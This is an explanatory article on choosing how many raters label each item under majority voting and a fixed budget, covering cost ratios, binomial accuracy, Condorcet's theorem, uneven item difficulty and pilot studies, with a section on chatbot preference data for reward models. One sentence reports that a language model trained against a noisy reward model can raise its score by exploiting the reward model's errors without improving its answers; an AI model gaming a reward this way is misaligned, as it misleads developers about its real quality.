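# How many raters should label each item? Majority voting, label accuracy and fixed budgets

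## What is being decided when raters are assigned to items?

Human labels are people's judgements about data, such as whether a photograph shows a storefront, whether a comment is offensive, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use these labels to train and test machine-learning models. Because people make mistakes and disagree, dataset builders often ask several people the same question and keep the answer that most of them give. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists many examples, including ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose makers combined the judgements of several crowd workers per image, and medical datasets labelled by majority vote among radiologists. But each extra label costs money that could instead pay for the first label on another item.

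An item is one thing that needs a label, such as an image, a comment or a pair of answers. A rater is a person who gives labels, usually one of many paid crowd workers. A vote is one label from one rater on one item, and k is the number of votes per item. Under majority voting, an item takes the label that more than half of its votes support. An odd k rules out ties when only two labels are possible. Single labelling means collecting one vote per item (k = 1) and spending the rest of the money on labelling more items.

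Suppose a company wants people to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and its budget covers 3,000 votes. It can collect one vote on each of 3,000 pairs, three votes on each of 1,000, or five on each of 600. All three plans are within common practice, since Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that most researchers use one to five raters per item. With one vote per pair, a single distracted rater can put a wrong label in the data. The majority of five people is more reliable, at least when the typical rater is right more often than wrong, but the company then labels 2,400 fewer pairs. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, describe the same choice as whether to spend the next dollar on relabeling an old example or labeling a new one.

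### What an item costs before anyone votes

Counting only votes leaves something out, because somebody also has to produce the items. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, give the example of a model that recognises whether two web pages describe the same product. Before any rater can vote, someone must extract the product information from both pages, work out how to compare it and check the result. For an image model, someone may have to go out and take the pictures. Preparation is a cost per item, and the company pays it once however many people then vote. So the budget has two parts:

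budget = number of items × (preparation cost + k × vote cost)

Dividing both sides by the cost of one vote gives a shorter form, in which the budget counts votes instead of money:

budget in votes = number of items × (ρ + k)

The cost ratio ρ is the cost of preparing one new item divided by the cost of one vote. If preparation costs 30 cents and a vote costs 10 cents, ρ is 3. Ipeirotis and colleagues ran experiments with ρ at 0, 3 and 10. The table applies those values to a budget that would buy 3,000 votes.

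| Cost ratio ρ | Items at k = 1 | Items at k = 3 | Items at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 3 | 750 | 500 | 375 |
| 10 | 272 | 230 | 200 |

When items are free, going from one vote per item to three cuts the number of items the company can label by two thirds. At ρ = 10, the same change cuts it by about 15%, since most of the money goes on preparation either way. Dorner and Hardt's main analysis and the experiments of Lin and colleagues include only the cost of votes, which amounts to setting ρ to zero, so a recommendation based on them may not hold when items are expensive.

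For comparisons of chatbot answers, ρ depends on which work is done once per item and which work every rater repeats. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for an earlier generation of chat models. Raters wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two variants of the model. Writing the prompt counts as preparation, but reading the exchange is part of each vote, because every further rater would have to read it all again. The conversation with just one of the two answers averaged about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), and raters had to read the second answer as well. An item like this can take effort to create and still have a modest ρ, because each vote is slow too. A company that draws prompts from its existing logs spends even less on preparation, little more than the price of generating two answers.

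### How comparisons train an AI system

Comparisons matter because a whole stage of training rests on them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate answers that people have written. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers next collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the scores so that they fit the votes. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

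P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developers then let the language model generate new answers, score them with the reward model instead of asking people to judge them, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from its original version.

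Consider a pair in which A is the better answer and the reward model already scores it two points above B. Under the formula, a correct vote widens that lead with a force of about 0.12, the probability the model gave to a vote for B. A mistaken vote for B narrows the lead with a force of about 0.88. At that gap, one mistake cancels about seven correct votes. Errors therefore shrink the differences the reward model has learned, and systematic errors can reverse them.

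The damage carries over into the system that trains on the scores. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how reward models memorise mistaken labels, after which training can raise the language model's score by exploiting the resulting errors without improving its answers. Conversely, Touvron and colleagues expected any improvement in the reward model, other things being equal, to translate directly into a better chat model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they still learn from the same votes.

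A few bad labels do not ruin a reward model. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on intact labels averaged 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer. The average fell to 0.757 when half of the training labels were replaced with random ones, and to 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were. The loss with half the labels replaced is real but smaller than the amount of corruption might suggest, and it leaves open whether money is better spent on cleaner labels or on more comparisons. The kind of error also matters. When the experimenters shifted the labels systematically instead of randomising them, the average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846.

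### Three purposes for the same votes

Instead of using its 3,000 votes for training, the company might use them to decide what to do with each item, such as which of two replies to send a customer or whether to remove a comment. It then needs the right answer for every item, and it usually doesn't choose how many items there are. If users have reported 1,000 comments, all 1,000 need a decision, and a correct decision on one comment doesn't help a person whose own comment was wrongly removed.

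The goal of labeling training data is a model that does well on items outside the collection, and people may never look at the individual labels again. A learning algorithm draws on many similar items, so correct labels on some can partly make up for a wrong label on another, and a new item can supply information that is not available from a second vote on an old one.

The votes can also serve as the answer key for a test set, a collection of items that developers keep out of training and use to measure a model or compare two. The result is an average over items, and both mistakes in the key and the chance selection of items can distort it. A perfect model marked against a key that is 80% correct scores only 80%, which understates its accuracy. When developers compare two models, they mark both against the same faulty key, so its mistakes affect both scores.

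So the best k can differ from one purpose to another. Dorner and Hardt observe that dataset builders commonly collect more votes per item for test sets than for training data. Lin and colleagues share the intuition behind this practice, calling high label accuracy paramount in a test set. That intuition needs checking, because on a fixed budget more votes per item leave fewer items in the test. Even for test sets, no single split is always best. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that the trade-off between items and votes, and whether there is one at all, depends on the metric used to score the models.

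### What makes a label correct

Estimates of how often human comparisons are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that the share of wrong labels is 3.58% in HelpSteer, a public dataset of human feedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 47.77% in SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The SHP figure is questionable. If nearly half the labels were wrong at random, no model could match many more than 52% of them, yet one of Touvron and colleagues' reward models matched 80% on their SHP test. They used a much smaller selection of the data, and a model can predict errors that follow a pattern, so the two results may not strictly contradict each other. Part of the difficulty is that "wrong" has at least two meanings here.

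In one sense, the correct label is a fact that exists apart from the raters. A handwritten digit is a 7 because the writer meant a 7, and one of two answers to an arithmetic problem is correct because it gives the right sum. In the other sense, the correct label is the one that most of the rater population would give. Dorner and Hardt use this second definition. Their target is the majority vote that would result if every crowd worker labeled the item, and the votes a developer buys are a small sample of those votes, as in an opinion poll.

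The two meanings lead to different arithmetic. Item accuracy, p_i, is the probability that a randomly drawn rater labels item i correctly. If correctness is a fact, p_i can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, raters might compare two answers to a mathematics problem, where A is correct but clumsy and B is wrong but fluent. If 70% of them choose B, p_i is 0.3, and collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

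Under the population meaning, the same votes on the same pair give a p_i of 0.7, because B is now correct by definition. In general, let s be the share of the population that would choose A in a two-way choice. A is correct if s is above one half and B is correct if s is below it, so p_i is the larger of s and 1 − s and cannot fall below one half. It equals one half only when the population splits evenly. Neither label then has a majority, so the item has no correct answer under Dorner and Hardt's definition, and they assume that this case does not occur. The lower limit of one half also depends on there being only two options. With three, the most popular label might have the support of only 40% of raters.

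This floor simplifies the mathematics because it means that enough votes will always find the correct label. But this follows from how "correct" is defined, and it doesn't help a user who needed the right answer to the mathematics problem. The definition also makes correctness depend on which population is chosen. If a company wants to know what its users prefer but polls crowd workers with different tastes, it can get a very precise measure of the workers' preferences rather than its users'.

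In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) draw a slightly different line, between tasks with one shared truth, such as recognising digits or objects, and tasks such as judging toxicity or sentiment, where each rater may have their own truth. In one of their examples, one rater marks the remark "You're being ridiculous" as offensive on two separate occasions and another marks it as inoffensive both times, and neither has made a mistake. A population majority still exists for such a remark, but a vote against the majority may reflect a settled opinion instead of an error, and a developer cannot tell which from the vote count alone.

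A common rule of thumb bases the number of raters on this distinction. For objective features of an AI system's logs, such as the number of messages, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends direct measurement or one careful person, with extra people if needed to catch lapses of attention. For subjective features, it recommends several raters. This is reasonable, but facts can be hard to see, and one careful person may well miss the error in a fluent proof. A batch of comparisons can also contain both kinds of item. In one example from *CleanRM* (2026), a response breaks an explicit instruction, so the preference is clear. In another, the choice is between practical help and empathy, and both responses can be reasonable. The company's 3,000 votes will probably cover pairs of both kinds, and the budget equation does not distinguish between them.

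## How accurate is the majority when all items are equally hard?

In the simplest case, every item is equally hard and every rater equally good, so each vote is right with the same probability p. Raters also err independently, so one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make the next rater more likely to repeat it. Real votes break these assumptions to some degree, but under them we can calculate the majority's accuracy exactly from p and the number of raters.

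With three votes, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. The one wrong vote can come from any of the three raters, so the second case has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding the two gives the majority accuracy:

M_3(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.7 this comes to 0.784. A company that collects three votes on each of 1,000 pairs can then expect about 216 wrong labels, against 300 with one vote per pair. For any odd k, the same reasoning gives a binomial sum:

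M_k(p) = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), for j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here j is the number of correct votes, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k raters are right. The table shows the majority's accuracy, and its last column shows the smallest odd k that reaches 95%.

| p | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | Votes for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 67 |
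| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 3 |

At p = 0.7, fifteen votes fall about 0.001 percentage points short of the 95% target. If items cost nothing to prepare, 3,000 votes are enough for 95% accuracy on 1,000 pairs when p is 0.9, but on only 44 pairs when p is 0.6.

### Why the gains shrink

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, show where the gain from extra votes comes from. Start with an odd number of votes, 2m − 1, and add two. The new votes can change the winner only if the old ones split as evenly as an odd number allows, m against m − 1. If the correct answer is one vote behind, two correct votes rescue it. If it is one vote ahead, two wrong votes overturn it. These two events have the probabilities

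rescue: C(2m − 1, m) p^(m − 1) (1 − p)^m × p²

overturn: C(2m − 1, m) p^m (1 − p)^(m − 1) × (1 − p)²

and the gain is the difference between them:

M_(2m+1) − M_(2m−1) = (2p − 1) C(2m − 1, m) (p(1 − p))^m

For p = 0.7, going from one vote to three adds 0.4 × 1 × 0.21 = 0.084. Going from three to five adds 0.053, and from five to seven 0.037. Dividing one gain by the one before shows that each is smaller by the factor

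4p(1 − p) × (2m + 1)/(2m + 2)

which is always below 1. Close splits become rarer as votes accumulate, so new votes have fewer chances to matter. How quickly this happens depends mostly on 4p(1 − p). That is 0.36 at p = 0.9, where successive pairs of votes add 7.2, 1.9 and 0.6 percentage points. At p = 0.6 it is 0.96, and the gains start lower but hardly fade: 4.8, 3.5 and 2.8 points.

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by (2p − 1)p(1 − p). The gain is small when p is close to one half, because the two new votes are almost as likely to overturn a correct label as to correct a wrong one. It is also small when p is close to 1, because the first vote is rarely wrong. The gain peaks at 9.6 percentage points, when p ≈ 0.79. Ipeirotis and colleagues conclude that a little repetition helps most at moderate noise levels, and that at p = 0.9 going from three raters to eleven brings little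 benefit.

That conclusion depends on measuring the gain in percentage points. Three votes remove 72% of the errors at p = 0.9, 28% at p = 0.7 and 12% at p = 0.6, so they help accurate raters most when the gain is measured as a share of errors. A developer who needs very clean labels may reasonably care more about that share.

### Why an even number of votes adds nothing

Suppose the company adds a fourth vote to three and tosses a coin whenever the result is 2–2. The fourth vote can change the label only by turning a 2–1 split into a tie. It makes a correct label wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) × (1 − p) × ½, since the first three votes must favor the correct answer 2–1, the fourth must be wrong and the coin must pick the wrong answer. It makes a wrong label correct with probability 3p(1 − p)² × p × ½. Both products equal 3p²(1 − p)²/2, so they cancel and M_4 = M_3. The same cancellation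 happens at every even k.

Using two raters per pair and settling disagreements by coin toss is therefore only as accurate as using one rater, and it costs twice as much. Within the usual range of one to five raters, only odd numbers make sense for plain majority voting. A second or fourth rater can still be useful if the company breaks ties by a better method than a coin toss, such as asking another rater.

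### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

The Marquis de Condorcet worked on the same problem in 1785, with jurors in place of raters. His jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that jurors are independent and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy increases with the (odd) number of jurors and approaches 1.

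The first conclusion follows from the formula for two extra votes, because 2p − 1 is positive whenever p is above one half. The second follows from the law of large numbers. As votes accumulate, the share of correct ones settles near p, so if p is above one half, that share almost certainly ends up above one half. According to the encyclopedia entry, this second conclusion is suspect because real voters share evidence that can mislead them all, and adding more votes doesn't fix that.

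Under the same assumptions, majority voting is also the best way to combine votes from equally reliable raters. Shteingart and colleagues prove this for two answers that are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and each vote for B divides them by the same factor, so the odds depend only on the difference between the two counts.

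When p is below one half, the theorem reverses and extra votes make the majority less accurate. When p is exactly one half, they make no difference. Swapping "right" and "wrong" gives M_k(1 − p) = 1 − M_k(p), so the table also covers raters who are usually wrong. For the mathematics problem with the fluent wrong answer, where p was 0.3, one vote gives the correct label 30% of the time, three votes 21.6% and seven votes 12.6%. Single labelling is both the cheapest and the most accurate plan for such items, though it would be better to find raters who can check the mathematics.

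### How fast errors disappear

Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, worked out how fast the error falls when the number of votes is large. For equally good raters, the probability of a wrong majority behaves like

error ≈ e^(−k·I), where I = −ln(2√(p(1 − p)))

In the long run, each extra vote multiplies the error by 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.98 at p = 0.6, 0.92 at 0.7, 0.80 at 0.8 and 0.60 at 0.9. The estimated number of votes needed for an error of ε is therefore about ln(1/ε)/I, where I = −ln(2√(p(1 − p))). This estimate is poor for small k because it leaves out a factor that also shrinks as k grows. At p = 0.6, it gives 147 votes for 95% accuracy, when 67 are enough. It is much better for comparing raters of different quality.

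Near one half the rate simplifies. Since 4p(1 − p) = 1 − (2p − 1)², I is approximately (2p − 1)²/2, and the required k grows in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)². The reason is a race between two quantities. After k votes, correct votes lead wrong ones by k(2p − 1) on average, while chance moves that lead up or down by roughly √k. The lead has to be some fixed multiple of the chance variation before the majority is reliable, so √k must grow like 1/(2p − 1), and k like its square. For 95% accuracy the constant is about 2.7:

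k ≈ 2.7/(2p − 1)²

Lowering p from 0.7 to 0.6 halves 2p − 1 and raises the required number of votes about fourfold, from 17 to 67. At p = 0.55, about 270 votes are required. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that with 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is correct only 73.7% of the time.

A standard bound with the same scaling holds for any k. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses it in the form that the error is at most 2e^(−k(2p − 1)²/2). The bound is conservative, and using it to guarantee 95% accuracy at p = 0.6 would require the company to buy 185 votes per item.

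Given these numbers, raising p is an attractive alternative to raising k. At the 95% target, instructions that improve rater accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 reduce the votes needed per item by 50. Giving each rater more time can also raise p. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) compares one person who has all the available time with a group that divides it. Suppose a rater starts at 50% accuracy and gains 10 percentage points with every minute of study. One rater with three minutes reaches 80%. Three raters with a minute each reach 60%, and their majority reaches only 64.8%, for the same total paid time. Arrhenius and Markström found that a three-person group can be more accurate than the lone judge only if its members learn more than twice as fast, and is always more accurate only if they learn more than three times as fast.

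The paper acknowledges that its assumption of a steady learning rate favors a single rater who takes longer, because people usually learn less from the third minute than from the first. If a rater is 75% accurate after one minute and 80% accurate after three, the majority of three one-minute votes is more accurate, at 84.4%, than one three-minute vote. But a company that gets extra votes by rushing its raters may well end up with worse labels.

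### More than two answers

With three or more possible labels, an item may have no majority label, so dataset builders usually take the most common one, a method called plurality voting. List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to this method. Their version requires the correct label to be more probable than any single wrong label, even if its probability is below one half. If raters choose the correct label 40% of the time and two wrong ones 35% and 25% of the time, the correct label wins outright in 60.5% of votes with 51 raters and 83.4% with 301.

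For a given p, more options usually help, because mistaken raters split their votes. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the result of three votes is correct 64.8% of the time with two options. With three options and errors divided equally between the two wrong ones, this rises to 69.6%, because some two-to-one defeats become three-way ties that a random draw can settle correctly. The advantage disappears if one wrong answer attracts nearly all the mistakes.

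### The formula against real votes

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) ran an early and influential test of small crowds in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to collect ten votes per item on five language tasks that experts had already labelled. Workers rated the emotions in headlines, rated how similar two words are, judged whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment), decided which of two events came first, and picked the intended sense of the word "president". The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

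In the headline task, it took on average four non-experts to match one expert. Snow and colleagues averaged the workers' numerical scores rather than taking a majority vote, and measured how well the averages correlated with the scores of other experts. The number of workers needed varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten did not match one expert.

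The two tasks with two possible answers are a fairer test of the binomial formula. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) reports average worker accuracy of 83.7% for entailment and 84.1% for event order. Ten votes with random tie-breaking give the same majority-vote accuracy as nine, so the comparison is with M_9.

| Task | Average worker | Predicted for ten votes | Observed for ten votes |
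|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 83.7% | 99.2% | 89.7% |
| Event order | 84.1% | 99.3% | 94% |

The formula predicts almost perfect labels, but the real majority made about thirteen times as many mistakes on entailment as predicted. Part of the problem is the value of p, which is an average over workers and so gives someone who labelled 20 items the same weight as someone who labelled all 800. The busiest entailment worker labelled all 800 with an accuracy of 50.63%, according to *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (2017). One such worker among ten cannot explain the gap, because nine workers at 83.7% and one at 50% would still reach about 98.5%. Most of the rest probably comes from other weak workers who labelled many items, shared mistakes and a core of hard items. For the formula to give the observed 89.7%, p would have to be about 0.70.

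Snow and colleagues recovered some of the loss by weighting workers' votes according to their record on items with known answers, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on entailment and 3.4 on event order. On the "president" task, the majority was already right on all 177 examples. The experts' key was wrong on the one example where the two disagreed, which the workers had decided by nine votes to one.

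Results for one set of image labels are closer to the formula. In *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018), workers with a mean accuracy of 69.2% labelled each image about 2.5 times, and majority voting was 76.9% accurate. For two options, the formula gives 69.2% with two votes and 77.4% with three. The result is near the top of that range, as expected when workers choose from more than two labels.

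An average of four understandably became a habit of using three to five raters, since four votes are no better than three under majority voting and the nearest odd numbers are three and five. Later work gives other reasons for similar numbers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human raters, recommends at least three people because two provide no consensus to compare the model with. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (2026), found stable results across panel sizes and chose three votes per item as the cheapest option. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) describes three raters as the practical minimum for a stable estimate of how much raters agree.

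None of these reasons shows that three votes make a label accurate. Whether they do depends on p, which can be low for preferences. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared individual raters with panels of eight to ten people who judged the same responses. A single rater picked the panel's winner about 60% of the time, and it took about three raters on average to reach a match that held as more were added. Because three is an average, many pairs needed more, and at p = 0.6 the formula gives three votes an accuracy of only 65%. Even the upper end of the usual range is too low for some purposes. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that five to ten responses per item do not support reliable significance tests for many common metrics.

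## What changes when some items are harder than others?

The formula M_k(p) assumes that every item is equally hard, and few real batches are like that. In a batch of chatbot comparisons, nearly every rater can see that a correct answer beats an obviously broken one, while two competent answers may split raters almost evenly. To allow for this, we give each item its own accuracy p_i, apply the formula to each item separately and average the results:

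average majority accuracy = mean of M_k(p_i) over all items

With one vote per item, this equals the average rater accuracy p, whether or not some items are harder than others. With three or more votes, the spread of p_i matters, and it usually makes voting less useful than M_k(p) suggests.

### Why the simple formula overstates the gain

Suppose raters are always right on half of the company's pairs and right 60% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 0.8, for which the simple formula gives a three-vote accuracy of 0.896. But extra votes cannot improve accuracy on the pairs that raters always get right, and three votes raise it only from 0.6 to 0.648 on the others. The true three-vote accuracy is (1 + 0.648)/2 = 0.824, so three votes add 2.4 percentage points instead of 9.6.

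The reason lies in the shape of the curve. Its slope is

slope of M_k at p = k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((k − 1)/2)

and p(1 − p) shrinks as p moves from one half towards 1, so above one half the curve rises but keeps flattening. Start with two items at 0.8, then move one up to 1 and the other down to 0.6. Three-vote accuracy rises by 0.104 on the easier item and falls by 0.248 on the harder one. Jensen's inequality is the general rule: when a curve bends this way (when it is concave), the average of its values is never higher than its value at the average. Dorner and Hardt conclude that equal difficulty is the best case for collecting several votes per item. Their extreme counterexample is a batch in which every p_i is either 0 or 1, where extra votes change nothing.

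For three votes, the shortfall has a simple form if the p_i lie symmetrically around their average:

mean of M_3(p_i) = M_3(p) − 3(2p − 1) × Var(p_i)

Var(p_i) is the variance of the p_i, their average squared distance from p. In the example it is 0.2² = 0.04, so the shortfall is 3 × 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.072, the gap between 0.896 and 0.824.

Jensen's inequality applies here only if rater accuracy is above one half on every item. Below one half the curve bends the other way, so a batch with items on both sides can have a higher three-vote accuracy than the simple formula gives. If accuracy is 0.75 on 80% of items and every rater is wrong on the rest, the average is 0.6 and three votes give 0.675, while the simple formula gives 0.648. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that once the average p reaches 0.75, M_3(p) is the highest three-vote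 accuracy that any mix of items can produce, and (9p − 1)/8 is the lowest. At an average of 0.8, three-vote accuracy can be anywhere from 0.775 to 0.896, so three votes can be less accurate than one. Liu studied repeated answers from a language model, but the mathematics is the same if we treat each answer as a vote.

### When extra votes do harm

By Condorcet's theorem and its reverse, average majority accuracy approaches this limit as k grows:

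share of items with p_i above ½ + half the share with p_i exactly ½

Majority-vote accuracy can rise above this limit and then fall back toward it. Suppose 80% of the company's pairs are easy, with p_i = 0.9, and 20% are slightly misleading, with p_i = 0.45.

| Votes per item | Easy items | Misleading items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.425 | 0.863 |
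| 5 | 0.991 | 0.407 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.392 | 0.876 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.379 | 0.875 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.864 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.156 | 0.831 |

Accuracy peaks at seven votes and then falls towards 0.800, the share of easy items. On easy items, splits close enough for two more votes to change the label soon become rare, so extra votes add little. Such splits remain common on misleading items, where each extra pair of votes is slightly more likely to overturn a correct label than to fix a wrong one. When the number of votes rises from five to seven, easy items raise overall accuracy by 0.47 percentage points and misleading items lower it by 0.30. From seven to nine, the gain is 0.15 and the loss is 0.26.

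The harm builds up slowly here. By the rule for p = 0.55, the mirror image of 0.45, the batch's accuracy takes about 270 votes per pair to fall back to the 0.810 of single labelling. A company that buys nine votes instead of five has mostly wasted money rather than damaged its labels. Extra votes do more harm when misleading items are more numerous or more misleading. They lower accuracy on an item at 0.3 by exactly as much as they raise it on one at 0.7, because M_k(0.3) + M_k(0.7) = 1 at every k. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that two batches have the same accuracy at every k only when they differ by such mirror-image pairs.

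Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this rise and fall when they took majority votes over repeated answers from GPT-3.5, an older language model. On high-school physics questions, extra votes improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on hard ones. For a batch with one easy and one misleading group, they derive the best number of votes:

k* = 2 × ln[(easy share × (2p_easy − 1)) / (misleading share × (1 − 2p_misleading))] / ln[p_misleading(1 − p_misleading) / (p_easy(1 − p_easy))]

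The formula applies when accuracy rises before it falls. In the example, it gives 2 × ln(32)/ln(2.75) ≈ 6.9, which is consistent with the peak at seven.

Human raters are also right less than half the time on some items. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for CIFAR10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 votes each. The average rater was 94.87% accurate. If all the photographs were equally hard, combining 51 such votes would produce practically no errors, yet the most common label was wrong for 78 photographs (0.78%). The answer key may be wrong for some of these. On the others, most people chose the wrong category, so more votes are unlikely to help.

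None of this can happen under the population meaning of "correct", which keeps every p_i at one half or above.

### A smooth spread of difficulty

Real items rarely fall into two groups. A continuous spread is often described with the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters that set the average and the width. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of 𝛿-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, use it to describe uncertainty about p_i. If both parameters are below 1, most items are either very easy or very misleading. For more complicated cases, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis combine several beta curves, such as one that peaks near 0.9 and another that peaks near 0.1.

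The Beta(4,1) distribution has an average of 0.8 and a density of 4p³, so items become steadily more common towards p_i = 1, with a thin tail of hard ones. Averaging the binomial formula over this distribution gives a beta-binomial calculation. For Beta(4,1) and odd k, the result simplifies to

share of wrong labels = (k + 5)(k + 7) / (16(k + 2)(k + 4))

| Votes per item | Every item at 0.8 | Beta(4,1), average 0.8 |
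|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.881 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.894 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.921 |
| 51 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.9375 |

Going from one vote to three still adds almost six points, but going from three to seven adds less than four, about half the gain for equally hard items. The limit is 0.9375 because 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of the items have a less than one-half chance of being labeled correctly by a rater. Five votes on equally hard items are more accurate than any number of votes on this batch. A developer who relied on the average alone would plan for seven votes per item to reach 95% accuracy, which majority voting cannot reach here.

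Accuracy also approaches its limit slowly, even though no group of items makes it fall after a peak. The items whose accuracy can still improve at k = 21 are those that a rater labels correctly with probability just above one half, and they need very large numbers of votes.

### What pairwise agreement measures

To choose k, the company needs to know how the p_i are distributed. It usually starts with pairwise agreement, A, which is the share of cases in which two raters give the same item the same label. A costs less to measure because it requires only two votes per item and no answer key.

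With two possible labels, two independent raters agree on item i if both are right, with probability p_i², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p_i)². The sum is 1 − 2p_i + 2p_i². Averaging over items, and using the fact that the mean of p_i² is p² + Var(p_i), gives

A = p² + (1 − p)² + 2 × Var(p_i)

High agreement can therefore come from accurate raters or from large differences between items. If the company assumes that its items are equally hard, the variance is zero and it can solve for p:

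p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If all items are equally hard, 73% agreement between two raters implies that p is 0.84. If p instead varies across items as Beta(4,1), which has a variance of 0.0267, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.053 = 0.733, also 73%. Agreement is also about 73% if 47% of the items are obvious to everyone and raters guess at random between two labels on the other 53%.

| Batch with 73% agreement | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Limit |
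|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item at 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Obvious items and coin tosses | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Five votes per item are enough to reach 95% accuracy in the batch of equally hard items, but no number of votes is enough in the other two batches. In the batch with coin tosses, adding a second or third vote does not improve accuracy at all. Therefore, k cannot be chosen from agreement alone.

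The agreement rate can still rule out some plans. Liu shows that going from one vote to three changes accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate. At 73% agreement, three votes could add up to about 13 points, so the limit doesn't rule out much. At 98% agreement, they could add at most one point, so the company can use one vote per item rather than three. Those labels may still be wrong, since raters can agree on the same mistake.

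### Pilots and items with known answers

A pilot study with many votes on a few items can distinguish these batches. Suppose the company collects ten votes on each of 100 pairs. If every pair is at 0.84, it should expect about 17 unanimous results and 6 splits of 6–4 or closer, compared with about 29 and 17 under Beta(4,1). Agreement is 73% in both cases, but the pilot will probably show the difference. It uses 1,000 votes, a third of the company's budget, but the labels remain usable.

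Chance makes the raw vote shares look more varied than the items are. With k votes per item,

variance of vote shares = Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / k

so ten votes on identical items at 0.84 still give shares with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The company has to subtract the second term before it concludes that its items differ. The full pilot majority isn't a perfect yardstick either. On an item at 0.55, the majority of 15 votes matches the majority of the whole population only about 65% of the time.

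If correctness means the population's preference, a large enough pilot is enough to predict majority accuracy at each k. If correctness is a fact, votes alone can't show whether the majority is right, because the expected split is the same whether p_i is 0.7 or 0.3. In the batch with the misleading fifth, replacing every 0.45 with 0.55 leaves the expected vote splits unchanged. Accuracy with single labelling rises only from 0.81 to 0.83, but accuracy at 101 votes rises from 0.831 to 0.969. Extra votes eventually lower accuracy in the original batch but keep raising it in the altered one, and no number of them will show which batch the company has.

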